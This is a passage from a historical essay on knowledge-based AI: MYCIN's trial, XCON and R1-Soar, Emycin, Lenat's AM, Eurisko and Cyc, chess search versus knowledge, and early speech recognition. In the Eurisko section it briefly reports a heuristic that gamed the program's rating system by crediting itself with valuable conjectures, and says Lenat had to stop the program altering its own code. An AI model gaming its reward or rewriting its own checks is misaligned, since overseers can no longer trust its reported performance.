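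| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is reasonable to conclude that MYCIN performed at their level on these cases. It also prescribed drugs sparingly, whereas the patients' own doctors often prescribed two or three when one or none would have been enough.

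The judges' disagreement lowered everyone's score. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the study's main limitation, though they added that MYCIN had also done well in less formal tests on several hundred others.

The trial is a rather indirect measure of steering. The patients had already received treatment, so nobody could observe what MYCIN's advice would have done for them. People had also examined the patients and written down the findings that mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's skill. Because the trial compared the whole program with people, it could not show how much of the performance came from the rules and how much from the way MYCIN used them. Yu and colleagues credited both, citing the program's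 knowledge of meningitis, which was more comprehensive than most physicians', and the fact that a program never fails to consider a rare disease.

### XCON, and the same task in Soar

XCON, originally called R1, was tested in daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer that sold its VAX machines in many combinations of parts. XCON turned a customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. It worked by *forward chaining*, in the opposite direction from MYCIN. It started from the order and applied whichever rules fitted until the configuration was complete. Its rules were good enough that it rarely had to undo a step.

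The Communications of the ACM column reports that the first release had 480 rules and that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Companies have reasons to count such savings generously, but DEC relied on XCON for years and would have noticed if the machines had arrived with missing parts.

An experiment with part of XCON's task showed what happens when a system has less knowledge, which neither the MYCIN trial nor DEC's accounts show. It used Soar, the successor to GPS and a general architecture that treats every task as a search. Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When these rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an *impasse* and sets a subgoal of resolving it, often by trying the options and comparing the results. It can then store the answer as a new rule, a process its designers called *chunking*, after the chunks in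 the chess research.

*R1-Soar* (1985) describes how Rosenbloom, Laird, McDermott and colleagues rebuilt about a quarter of XCON's functions in Soar. They ran the rebuilt version on a small order with different amounts of knowledge about which steps to prefer. The table gives the number of decisions Soar needed, including the results with chunking that the Soar group reported.

| Knowledge about which steps to prefer | Without learning | While learning | Same order again, after learning |
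|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| Some | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| Full | 150 | 90 | 7 |

Expert knowledge reduced the search by a factor of more than eleven. That supports the knowledge principle more directly than XCON's commercial success does, because the architecture and the order being configured stayed the same while the knowledge changed. But Soar also completed the task without that knowledge, using general search and the descriptions it had been given of the parts and permitted steps. Chunking then reduced the search further by storing the results.

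The seven decisions in the last column come from repeating an order that Soar had just completed, so the figure mostly measures memory. On a larger order, search without guidance might have taken far too long. The experiment does show that a general method and domain knowledge can replace each other to some extent, and that a system can produce part of the knowledge itself.

### One engine in many fields

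Emycin, the shell left when MYCIN's medical rules are removed, could work only if those rules were separate from the program's reasoning. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter in a 1984 book about the project, recounts how William van Melle, a student at Stanford, began to test this in 1974. He used the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac to write fifteen rules for finding faults in the horn, and MYCIN's engine ran them successfully. The separation was imperfect because parts of the code used "organism" to mean "cause", but this was easy to fix.

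The horn problem was very simple and involved no uncertainty, so it used little of the engine. Emycin also had harder tests. The Stanford group rebuilt MYCIN itself on Emycin, and *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reported systems in several areas of medicine and one in engineering, SACON, which advised on how to analyse the strength of structures.

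A sample session from the Emycin manual shows how little the engine could do on its own. The user sets up a consultant for business problems and gives it a single rule: a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. The system recommends a large computer when asked about IBM's payroll, but reports that it cannot reach any conclusion when asked about Stanford's inventory. The engine works equally well in both cases, but the second query fails because the system has no rule about inventories.

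Even the engine was general only within limits. It suited problems where the possible answers are known in advance and the task is to weigh the evidence for each, such as choosing a drug or finding a faulty part. Configuring a computer is different because the answer has to be built step by step. Newell noted in his *Foreword* to the same book that MYCIN did so little search that one could regard it purely as a body of knowledge. He still thought Emycin was important because it put what the builders had learned into a form other people could use.

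### Brittleness and the cost of rules

Expert systems that matched specialists could fail absurdly just outside their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this brittleness. They imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that the car has measles. A person who runs out of expert knowledge can fall back on more general knowledge and methods. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit, for example, can use general electronics, compare the circuit with similar products, or turn it off and on again. Most expert systems had no such fallback when their rules didn't apply.

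Dendral's default setting was an early attempt to keep performance from dropping sharply when the program's specific knowledge ran out, but the program could fall back only on more chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded in 1987 that an intelligent system also needs very broad knowledge, and Lenat was already trying to write it down in a project called Cyc. Their explanation of brittleness qualifies the knowledge principle. If people handle unfamiliar problems by using general knowledge and analogies from distant fields, some of what they know carries over from one field to another, though it may be less powerful than expertise.

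The other difficulty was getting the rules in the first place, which researchers came to call the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Experts often cannot say how they reach a conclusion until they see someone else get it wrong. Lindsay and colleagues describe how Lederberg showed an early version of Dendral to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, who could see at once how stupid it was. The useful question was then what knowledge he had that the program lacked. Alan Duffield, a chemist in Djerassi's laboratory, then worked with Buchanan almost daily to turn such knowledge into rules.

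The work continued after a system was in use, because products and treatments changed. By 1989, according to the Communications of the ACM column, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost the company $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million, well below the savings DEC claimed. A large manufacturer could therefore save money with expert systems. Most other companies could not find or afford such specialists, which contributed to the collapse of the market.

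Brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck both made expert systems narrow. The systems were brittle because they lacked knowledge, and the bottleneck was the work people had to do to supply it. That work would shrink if a machine could acquire the knowledge itself.

### Would learned knowledge have been narrow too?

The MYCIN trial is good evidence that a few hundred rules and a simple way of applying them can match specialists on a well-defined task. XCON's years of service are evidence that such a system can be worth its cost. But every successful expert system of the period was both narrow and largely hand-built, so we can't tell from the trials whether writing the knowledge by hand made the systems narrow. Builders will make narrow systems when every new field needs its own interviews and maintenance staff, whether or not the underlying skills have much in common.

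Newell called AI a "case-study science" because each system combines many mechanisms, and researchers tend to move on to the next system before finding out which mechanisms produced the result. One way to find out is to change only one part of a system, as researchers did with R1-Soar when they varied its knowledge about which steps to prefer. To explain why expert systems were narrow, an experimenter would have to change where their knowledge came from.

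Dendral's builders took a first step toward programs that learn their own knowledge. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described Meta-DENDRAL, a program meant to draw plausible generalizations from data and organize them into a theory. It later found rules about how molecules break up, but it was as confined to chemistry as Dendral. This shows that learned knowledge can be narrow. However, Meta-DENDRAL had no opportunity to become broader, because it learned only from chemical data, using concepts that chemists had given it.

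## Eurisko, Cyc and the attempt to code broad knowledge by hand

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the Automated Mathematician (AM), a program that started from a few ideas about sets and searched for interesting mathematics. Unlike Meta-DENDRAL, it invented its own concepts. Lenat followed it with Eurisko, which also revised its own rules of thumb, and then with Cyc, an attempt to write down the knowledge that nearly everyone has. Lenat wanted generality, unlike most builders of expert systems, and he tried to achieve it through knowledge.

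### How AM found new concepts

AM had 243 heuristics and a list of rated tasks, and it always worked on the task with the highest rating. A typical task was to find examples of a concept. Some heuristics generated new concepts, and others rated how interesting the results were. If AM found very few examples of a concept, for instance, one heuristic was to try a looser version of it. AM returned to the concepts that scored well and built on them. In this way it reached arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew these ideas, but they had not been given to AM.

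Lenat explained why the method had worked so well in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the next program. AM stored each concept as a short program, written in the language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was too. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, also a sensible mathematical idea. AM was making small changes to these programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that many of the changes happened to make sense. As concepts built on one another, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes became much less likely to produce anything useful.

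In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued that AM was ultimately limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. AM could arrive at number theory, but it still had only the rules of thumb it started with.

This diagnosis is plausible, but Lenat was judging his own program and did not publish its code. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure despite its novel behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. Haase was more sympathetic in *Discovery Systems* (1987), pointing out that AI researchers usually dropped a project after a few examples, so Lenat's efforts to explain AM's problems were somewhat unusual.

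### Heuristics that change heuristics

As a remedy, Lenat had the program explore heuristics too. At first this failed badly, because many heuristics contained blocks of Lisp more than a page long, and a small change to one usually ruined it. Over six years Lenat split them into short labelled parts, such as a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant or an instruction to create a new concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics.

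In Eurisko, a heuristic is a concept like any other. It has a numerical worth, and other heuristics can inspect and alter it. Lenat describes one sequence:

1. A heuristic has often succeeded, so another heuristic proposes making a more general version of it.
2. Eurisko makes a copy and loosens its test of relevance by changing "and" to "or".
3. The copy passes this quick test more often but turns out to be truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deletes it.
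4. Eurisko writes several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It keeps the ones that prove useful.

One new heuristic in Eurisko exploited the rating system by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture, which raised its worth almost to the maximum. Lenat eventually had to stop the program from changing a small part of its own code.

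Eurisko also had a hierarchy with weak methods, such as generate-and-test and hill climbing, at the top and rules about particular weapons and materials at the bottom. Few of the weak methods produced a useful result, and their ratings fell. Lenat found that it was usually more efficient to devise a specific heuristic for a new situation. This supports the knowledge principle, and is notable because Lenat was looking for generality. It is weak evidence about other systems, however, because Lenat adjusted many of the ratings himself.

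### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is best known for winning a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship has about 50 features with roughly 10 possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. The battles involve few tactical choices, so the better fleet usually wins.

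Lenat described the game to Eurisko by adding 146 concepts by hand. He gave it a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the design the game's publishers had calculated was best. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided the next round of changes.

The fleet Eurisko entered in the July 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5. Eurisko's larger fleet could sustain these losses for longer, and after five exchanges the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko won the tournament. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast ships with no armour.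 Some of its more general heuristics still applied under the new rules, including one that recommended choosing values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Lenat played a large part in these wins. He reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and Eurisko and said that neither could have won alone, though he credited the program with all the innovative designs. The journalist George Johnson wrote that Eurisko had discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor". The 60/40 split is only Lenat's impression, because nobody tested how well either could design a fleet alone. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so a human player could also come up with the central idea.

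Much of what Eurisko found would be useless in a real navy. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat readily called such discoveries loopholes and noted that he had set out to win the tournament, not to improve naval warfare. He also said that programs like Eurisko work best in domains that are largely unexplored and too big to search exhaustively, and that they must be able to carry out or simulate experiments, though few attempts to steer events in the world come with an accurate simulator.

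Eurisko's record in other domains was uneven. It ran for about 500 hours on mathematics without finding a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, and it never played Go very well. By Lenat's account, it found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in just two domains, Traveller and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. He reported one direct transfer between them. After finding that symmetry was useful in circuits, Eurisko made its Traveller fleets symmetrical and recorded its experience with circuits as the reason. A general skill at steering outcomes would require this kind of transfer, but this is a single anecdote, and nobody measured whether symmetry helped the fleets.

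### The breadth hypothesis

Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries too. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) concluded in *CYC* that machine learning and automatic programming had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this idea into the *breadth hypothesis*, which says that a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge, or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields, to act intelligently in unexpected situations. A doctor who has run out of medical ideas might think of the infection as an invading army and ask how to contain it. Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to extend such analogies itself. Once it had matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons, it could take a military rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within and propose a new medical rule by substituting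 the matching terms.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that analogies work because different situations often share causes, which produce more similarities than people have noticed. They added that analogies would be less useful in a world with a vast number of kinds of cause, or only a couple. Analogies would also be less useful if people seldom met anything new, or if what they met was always utterly strange.

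If the breadth hypothesis is right, people's general ability to cope with the unexpected may consist largely of a lot of specific knowledge and ways of connecting it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had more hard evidence for the knowledge principle than for this hypothesis. Much of their evidence for breadth came from language. To understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", for example, a program has to know that statues don't fly and people do. This shows that understanding ordinary sentences takes broad knowledge, but not that distant analogies help to solve problems. For that, Lenat and colleagues relied mainly on introspection and on accounts of famous thinkers, such as Edison, whose motion picture camera began as a variation on the phonograph. Such accounts rarely mention the analogies that led nowhere.

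### What Cyc stores and how it reasons

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial research consortium in Texas. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but the team soon concentrated on facts that an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

Putting such knowledge into a formal language is slow. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, for example, or compared with the rest of the bird. A person had to notice the ambiguity and choose the intended meaning, which was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of aquatic birds.

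Cyc first stored each concept as a *frame*, a record with labelled slots for its properties. Around 1990 the team moved to a language based on logic, which could also represent beliefs and hypothetical situations. Many of Cyc's statements are defaults, which hold unless more specific information overrides them. Cyc can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that the bird is a penguin.

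Statements in Cyc belong to contexts, which its builders call *microtheories*. "Socrates is alive" is true in the context of 450 BC and false in the context of 1995. One context can inherit statements from another, so beliefs that Christians and Muslims share can sit in a broader context while their conflicting beliefs about Jesus stay in separate ones. Cyc can therefore hold contradictory statements without its whole store of knowledge becoming inconsistent. However, someone has to choose the right context for each new statement, which can take even a trained person several minutes.

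To answer a question, Cyc looks for values that would make a statement true. It can chain backwards, like MYCIN, or forwards, like XCON. A general theorem prover can attempt almost any question, but it is far too slow with millions of statements. The team therefore wrote specialized modules that each handle one type of reasoning quickly and post their results in a shared workspace for the others to use. Cyc had 20 such modules by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The team found that Cyc ran faster with its most general module switched off.

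Applying the knowledge in Cyc became a major engineering problem of its own, which is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that simple ways of reasoning would be enough.

### Forecasts, results and costs

The 1985 plan was to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Lenat and colleagues expected the work to get easier, because the more Cyc knew, the more often someone could copy a similar entry and edit it. After that, Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and, much later, by doing experiments.

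According to the Communications of the ACM column, Cyc had about 30 million rules by the 2020s, though that figure appears to include plain facts. A private company, Cycorp, took over the project in the mid-1990s and licensed the system. Cyc's known commercial uses resembled those of ordinary expert systems and database tools, and it still could not teach itself by reading.

Published figures for the project's cost and labour differ widely. The Communications of the ACM column reports that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. A later reconstruction, based on the company's statements and press interviews, estimates about $200 million and 2,000 person-years for the project's first four decades. The reconstruction's figures are consistent with each other, since they imply about $100,000 per person-year. The column's figures are hard to reconcile with the project's own documents.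 The 1985 plan assumed a team of about 20 and some 150 person-years of work to encode the 30,000 articles, and a 1995 progress report put the work of re-entering a million statements in the new language at 100 person-years. Four hundred people working for ten years would have supplied 4,000 person-years. The column's figures may describe MCC as a whole, which also ran other research programmes.

The column gives 2,000 person-years as Lenat's estimate of the work needed to encode an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, while the reconstruction gives the same figure as the work already done. Neither account is based on published budgets, so the dollar totals are best treated as rough.

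### The critics and the question of scale

McCarthy agreed that AI programs needed common sense and had called the lack of it the field's key problem. But when he commented on a draft of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in 1987, he doubted that a system could acquire it simply by adding more statements. MYCIN did not represent events happening in time or the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether someone could add these as extra rules or would have to rewrite the program on a new foundation, and whether everything would then need rewriting every five years. He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation but could keep its rules.

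McCarthy also asked how a system would combine subjects that nothing in its memory connected. Suppose it knows about horses and about children's birthday parties, and someone suggests bringing a horse to a party. The system has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what the others will do while one child rides, and how to handle a child who is frightened. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent. Cyc's move from frames to a logical language a few years later suggests that he had identified a real problem. The move took a lot of work because it meant re-entering a million statements.

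Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a more basic criticism in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", his 1991 review of an expanded version of the same paper. He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad claims about intelligence to a detailed plan without settling the questions in between, such as whether a statement's meaning depends on how and where someone uses it. He also thought that intelligence involves taking part in the world, which a store of descriptions does not do. Cyc's contexts partly address the first objection, because they let the truth of a statement vary with the circumstances, but they don't address the second, which bears directly on steering.

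Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the test of solving problems by distant analogy would come once Cyc had accumulated enough specific knowledge. This was a reasonable reply, since a small version might fail simply because it was small. But it is only an excuse unless someone says in advance how much knowledge is enough. Around 1991 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning more easily by reading than from its staff at about 10 million facts, which he hoped to reach by 1995. Cyc eventually held several times that many facts without learning to read on its own. In 2001 he suggested that a typical person knows about 100 million things, a figure Cyc has never come near. Its record therefore counts against the first estimate but does not show what a much larger system would do.

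Hand-coding did not give Cyc broad competence, and Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued about what to conclude from this. Broad knowledge may contribute less to general ability than Lenat believed. People may also be unable to put much of their common sense into words, or logical statements may be a poor way to store it. Any of these could explain the result, and the evidence from Cyc alone is not enough to tell which, because its builders never varied how the system got its knowledge while keeping the breadth the same.

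## Search against knowledge in chess, Go and speech recognition

Contests give rival AI designs the same task under the same rules, and chess has the longest series of them. Newell dated AI's dispute over search versus knowledge to 1965 to 1980, but chess programmers were still arguing about it in 1997. Winning and losing programs usually differ in several ways, so some of the most useful evidence comes from separate experiments in which someone changed only one part of a program.

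### Shannon's two strategies

The argument in chess goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories. He calculated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions, and a 40-move game can go in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that checked a million of these games every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop looking ahead long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning.

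Shannon's example of such an estimate, called an *evaluation function*, counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weakness in the pawns and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. The program scores the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. In one of Shannon's diagrams, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

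Shannon described two ways to search. A *type A* program examines every line of play to a fixed depth. A *type B* program examines only plausible lines, but follows them further, until the position is quiet. Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a million a second. The fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen, the score shows White a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. One of the masters de Groot studied considered only 44 positions before choosing a move, and Shannon thought a program should be selective too. But he thought it should calculate more than people do, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognizing situations.

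It is hard to write a rule that identifies plausible moves. Giving up a queen can look terrible when the checkmate it leads to is four moves away, and a program that discards the sacrifice never finds the mate. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A stronger.

The most important of those algorithms is *alpha-beta* search. Suppose the program has worked out that one possible move for White is worth +1, and then finds a reply to another move that leaves White at −7. It can drop that other move without looking at Black's remaining replies, because Black will never choose one that is better for White than −7. If the program examines the best moves first, a search of six turns with 30 choices at each examines about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million, and it picks the same move as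 the full search. Schaeffer (2001) reported in *A Gamut of Games* that most strong game programs come close to this ideal. Alpha-beta uses no knowledge of chess and works for any game of this kind, although good guesses about which moves to try first make it much faster.

### Belle and the value of looking further ahead

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a chess computer with specialized circuits, at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. That year it tied for first place in the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. In 1983 it became the first machine to reach the rank of master, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*.

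Thompson also used Belle to test the effect of search depth alone. Chess programmers measure depth in *plies*, each of which is one move by one player. Versions of Belle that differed by a single ply played 20-game matches, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. In a second experiment, versions searching from four to nine plies all played one another. An extra ply added around 200 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, where a 200-point advantage gives a player an expected score of about 76%.

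A rule of thumb from the same period was that doubling a machine's speed added 100 Elo points. If each additional ply takes about 5.5 times as long to search, it requires nearly two and a half doublings and should add about 250 points. Thompson's stronger versions gained less than that per ply. Accounts of his results disagree about whether the gains were shrinking, and matches of 20 games are too short to settle it. A version that scores 75% over 20 games might score anywhere from about 55% to 95% in the long run. The design may also overstate the benefit of deeper search, since the deeper version examines everything its twin does and more, which would not be true against an unrelated opponent.

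Belle's results suggested that a chess program could keep improving indefinitely with faster hardware and no new knowledge. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a chess program searching one ply deeper than an otherwise identical opponent took roughly 80% of the points in several experiments, whereas in Othello and checkers each additional ply helped less than the one before.

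Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) offered an explanation in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*. Either perfect knowledge of a game or the ability to search to its end would be enough for a program to play perfectly. Real programs have neither, but more of one can make up for less of the other. Using experiments in all three games, they argued that this trade-off has diminishing returns in chess too, and that the steady gains came from peculiarities of chess and of the programs that played it. In particular, the programs still made so many mistakes that there were always plenty for another ply of search to correct.

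Ernst Heinz confirmed this with a much larger version of Thompson's experiment. Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of its day, played 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies, and the benefit of an extra ply clearly shrank as the depth increased. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), a blog article, estimated that doubling a machine's speed had added about 50 rating points ten years earlier and closer to 30 by then. Guid and Bratko found, in more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games, that how quickly the returns diminish depends partly on the quality of the program's evaluation function, so the value of extra search relative to knowledge is not fixed.

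Knowledge also has diminishing returns. Researchers added knowledge to the chess program Phoenix one piece at a time. The most valuable piece, a simple count of the space and moves available, took no real expertise to write and accounted for almost half of the improvement. Each later addition brought less improvement and took more work. These results do not fit Lenat and Feigenbaum's curve, on which returns rise until a program reaches professional competence, because Phoenix played only at the level of a good club player.

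In checkers, a conclusion about the limits of search soon went out of date. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat the program Chinook by four wins to two. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, concluded that brute force alone would not be enough to defeat human champions at games as complex as checkers. But Chinook's developers kept enlarging its endgame database, which holds the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. By 2007 the database covered all positions with ten pieces or fewer, and the developers combined it with a search from the start of the game to prove that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The knowledge in the database itself came from search, as it did in Korf's program for the Rubik's Cube.

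### Deep Blue and the engines after it

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. Schaeffer contrasted the 200 million positions the machine examined each second with Kasparov's two. Sutton treats Deep Blue's win as a victory for search over human knowledge. Its builders did rely on search far more than the researchers who wanted a program to reason like a master.

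The team also put a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue. Its evaluation function could recognize about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook behind an advanced pawn, and the team set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare a library of openings, and Deep Blue had endgame databases like Chinook's. Between the two matches the team made the machine faster and also added well over a thousand features, so it is impossible to tell from the change in the result which improvement mattered. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence anyway. The speed figures can even support the opposite conclusion, because Kasparov nearly held his own while examining a hundred-millionth as many positions, so his knowledge of chess must have made up for an immense amount of search.

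Later engines suggest that the hand-written evaluation function was the part to replace. *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026), an overview of how the strongest programs work, describes each component as making up for the limits of another. For example, search needs an evaluation function, and the shortcuts that make search faster need safeguards against missing something. The evaluation function used to be a long list of hand-written terms, like Shannon's but far more elaborate. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, added a small neural network that does the same job, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written version.

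The network's input is a list of which piece stands on which square. One move changes only a few items on the list, so the program can update most of the calculation with some additions and subtractions instead of starting again. The network is still slower than the old formula, and Stockfish examined fewer positions per second after the switch, but it played much better. The programmers had given up some search for better knowledge, as Junghanns and Schaeffer's trade-off allows, but nobody had written this knowledge down. The network first learned to predict the scores that Stockfish reached after searching, so it can approximate the result of a search without running one.

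Stockfish still searches many millions of positions for each move. The strongest chess engines have turned out to need both search and knowledge, but programmers have mostly stopped supplying the knowledge themselves.

### Harpy, Hearsay-II and the statistical models

A chess program can simulate a move to see what it leads to, but a speech recognizer has only a recording from which to work out what the speaker said. In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech. A group led by Newell drew up the targets. A system had to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, spoken by several cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It could restrict them to an artificial grammar and a narrow subject, but it had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of their sentences. It also had to process a recording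 in no more than a few times the recording's length, on the fast computers that the group expected by 1976.

Two of the final systems came from Carnegie Mellon University, used almost the same vocabulary and answered requests for summaries of AI papers. One of them, *Hearsay-II*, consisted of about a dozen modules called knowledge sources. One module proposed syllables from the sounds, another proposed words from the syllables, and others judged which words could follow one another. The modules communicated only through a shared record called the *blackboard*, and Cyc's specialized modules later used a similar arrangement. The system could start from the words it had recognized most confidently, even in the middle of a sentence, and work outward in both directions.

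*Harpy* did most of its work in advance.

1. Before anyone spoke, a program took every sentence that the grammar allowed, replaced each word with its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the sounds where words met. It compiled the result into a single network of about 15,000 states, each standing for a short sound.
2. When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into brief segments and compared each with 98 stored sounds.
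3. It followed paths through the network from left to right. At each segment it kept the paths whose scores were close to the best and dropped the rest, a method known as *beam search*.
4. At the end of the recording, the best surviving path gave the sentence.

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the results in a 1977 review. The table includes the two other systems that reached the final tests, one from the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and one from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

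| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of words the grammar allowed next | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% |
| BBN | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Harpy was the clearest success because it met the target with several speakers. It also needed about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. But the test does not show that Harpy was more accurate, because Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents only two sentences out of 22. The other two systems also had to choose among three to six times as many words at each point, and these figures don't show how Harpy would have done under the same conditions.

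People supplied the grammar, pronunciations and rules for joining words for both Harpy and Hearsay-II, so this was not a contest between knowledge and statistics, although Sutton describes it as one that statistical methods won. Harpy's designers had borrowed the idea of a single network from Dragon, an earlier statistical system at Carnegie Mellon, but left out most of its probabilities. Harpy's advantage was a simple and efficient way to search knowledge that people had already arranged. Generality did not count in the ARPA tests, but Hearsay-II's blackboard design was arguably the more general of the two, and engineers went on to use blackboards for interpreting sonar signals and many other tasks.

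The statistical approach grew up mostly outside the programme, in a group that Frederick Jelinek led at IBM from 1972. The group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording *A*, the system looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes this product largest:

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce the recording. IBM calculated it with a *hidden Markov model*, which represents a word as a chain of states that the listener cannot observe. Each state has its own probabilities for the sounds it produces and for which state comes next. The second factor is the probability that someone would say *W* at all, which IBM estimated by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. Suppose the probability of the recording is 0.4 for both "two" and "too". If "two" follows the preceding words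 20 times in 1,000 and "too" follows them once, the products are 0.008 and 0.0004, so the system writes "two" without having been given any information about numerals or adverbs.

By the mid-1980s IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, if the speaker paused after each word and had first read it sample text. Its designers still chose the vocabulary and the form of the model, but the probabilities came from recordings and documents. Statistical systems came to dominate the agency's later contests. One such system, Sphinx, built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, recognized 96% of words in continuous speech from speakers whose voices it had not been trained on.

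Sphinx also provides a controlled comparison, which the 1976 tests lacked. It reached 96% accuracy with a grammar that left it the equivalent of about 20 words to choose from at each point. When its builders removed the grammar and let any of the 997 words follow any other, accuracy fell to 71%. The learning method and the sounds were the same, so the difference came from knowledge about which sentences people would say. Speech recognition still needed this sort of knowledge when IBM's word counts replaced hand-written grammars, and the counts could replace them because they supplied it.

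### AlphaGo without the human games

Shannon's approach did not work well in Go for decades, because a position typically offers about 250 moves and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. *The New Chess World Champion* said at the end of 2014 that people still had "some breathing room" at Go. Fifteen months later AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

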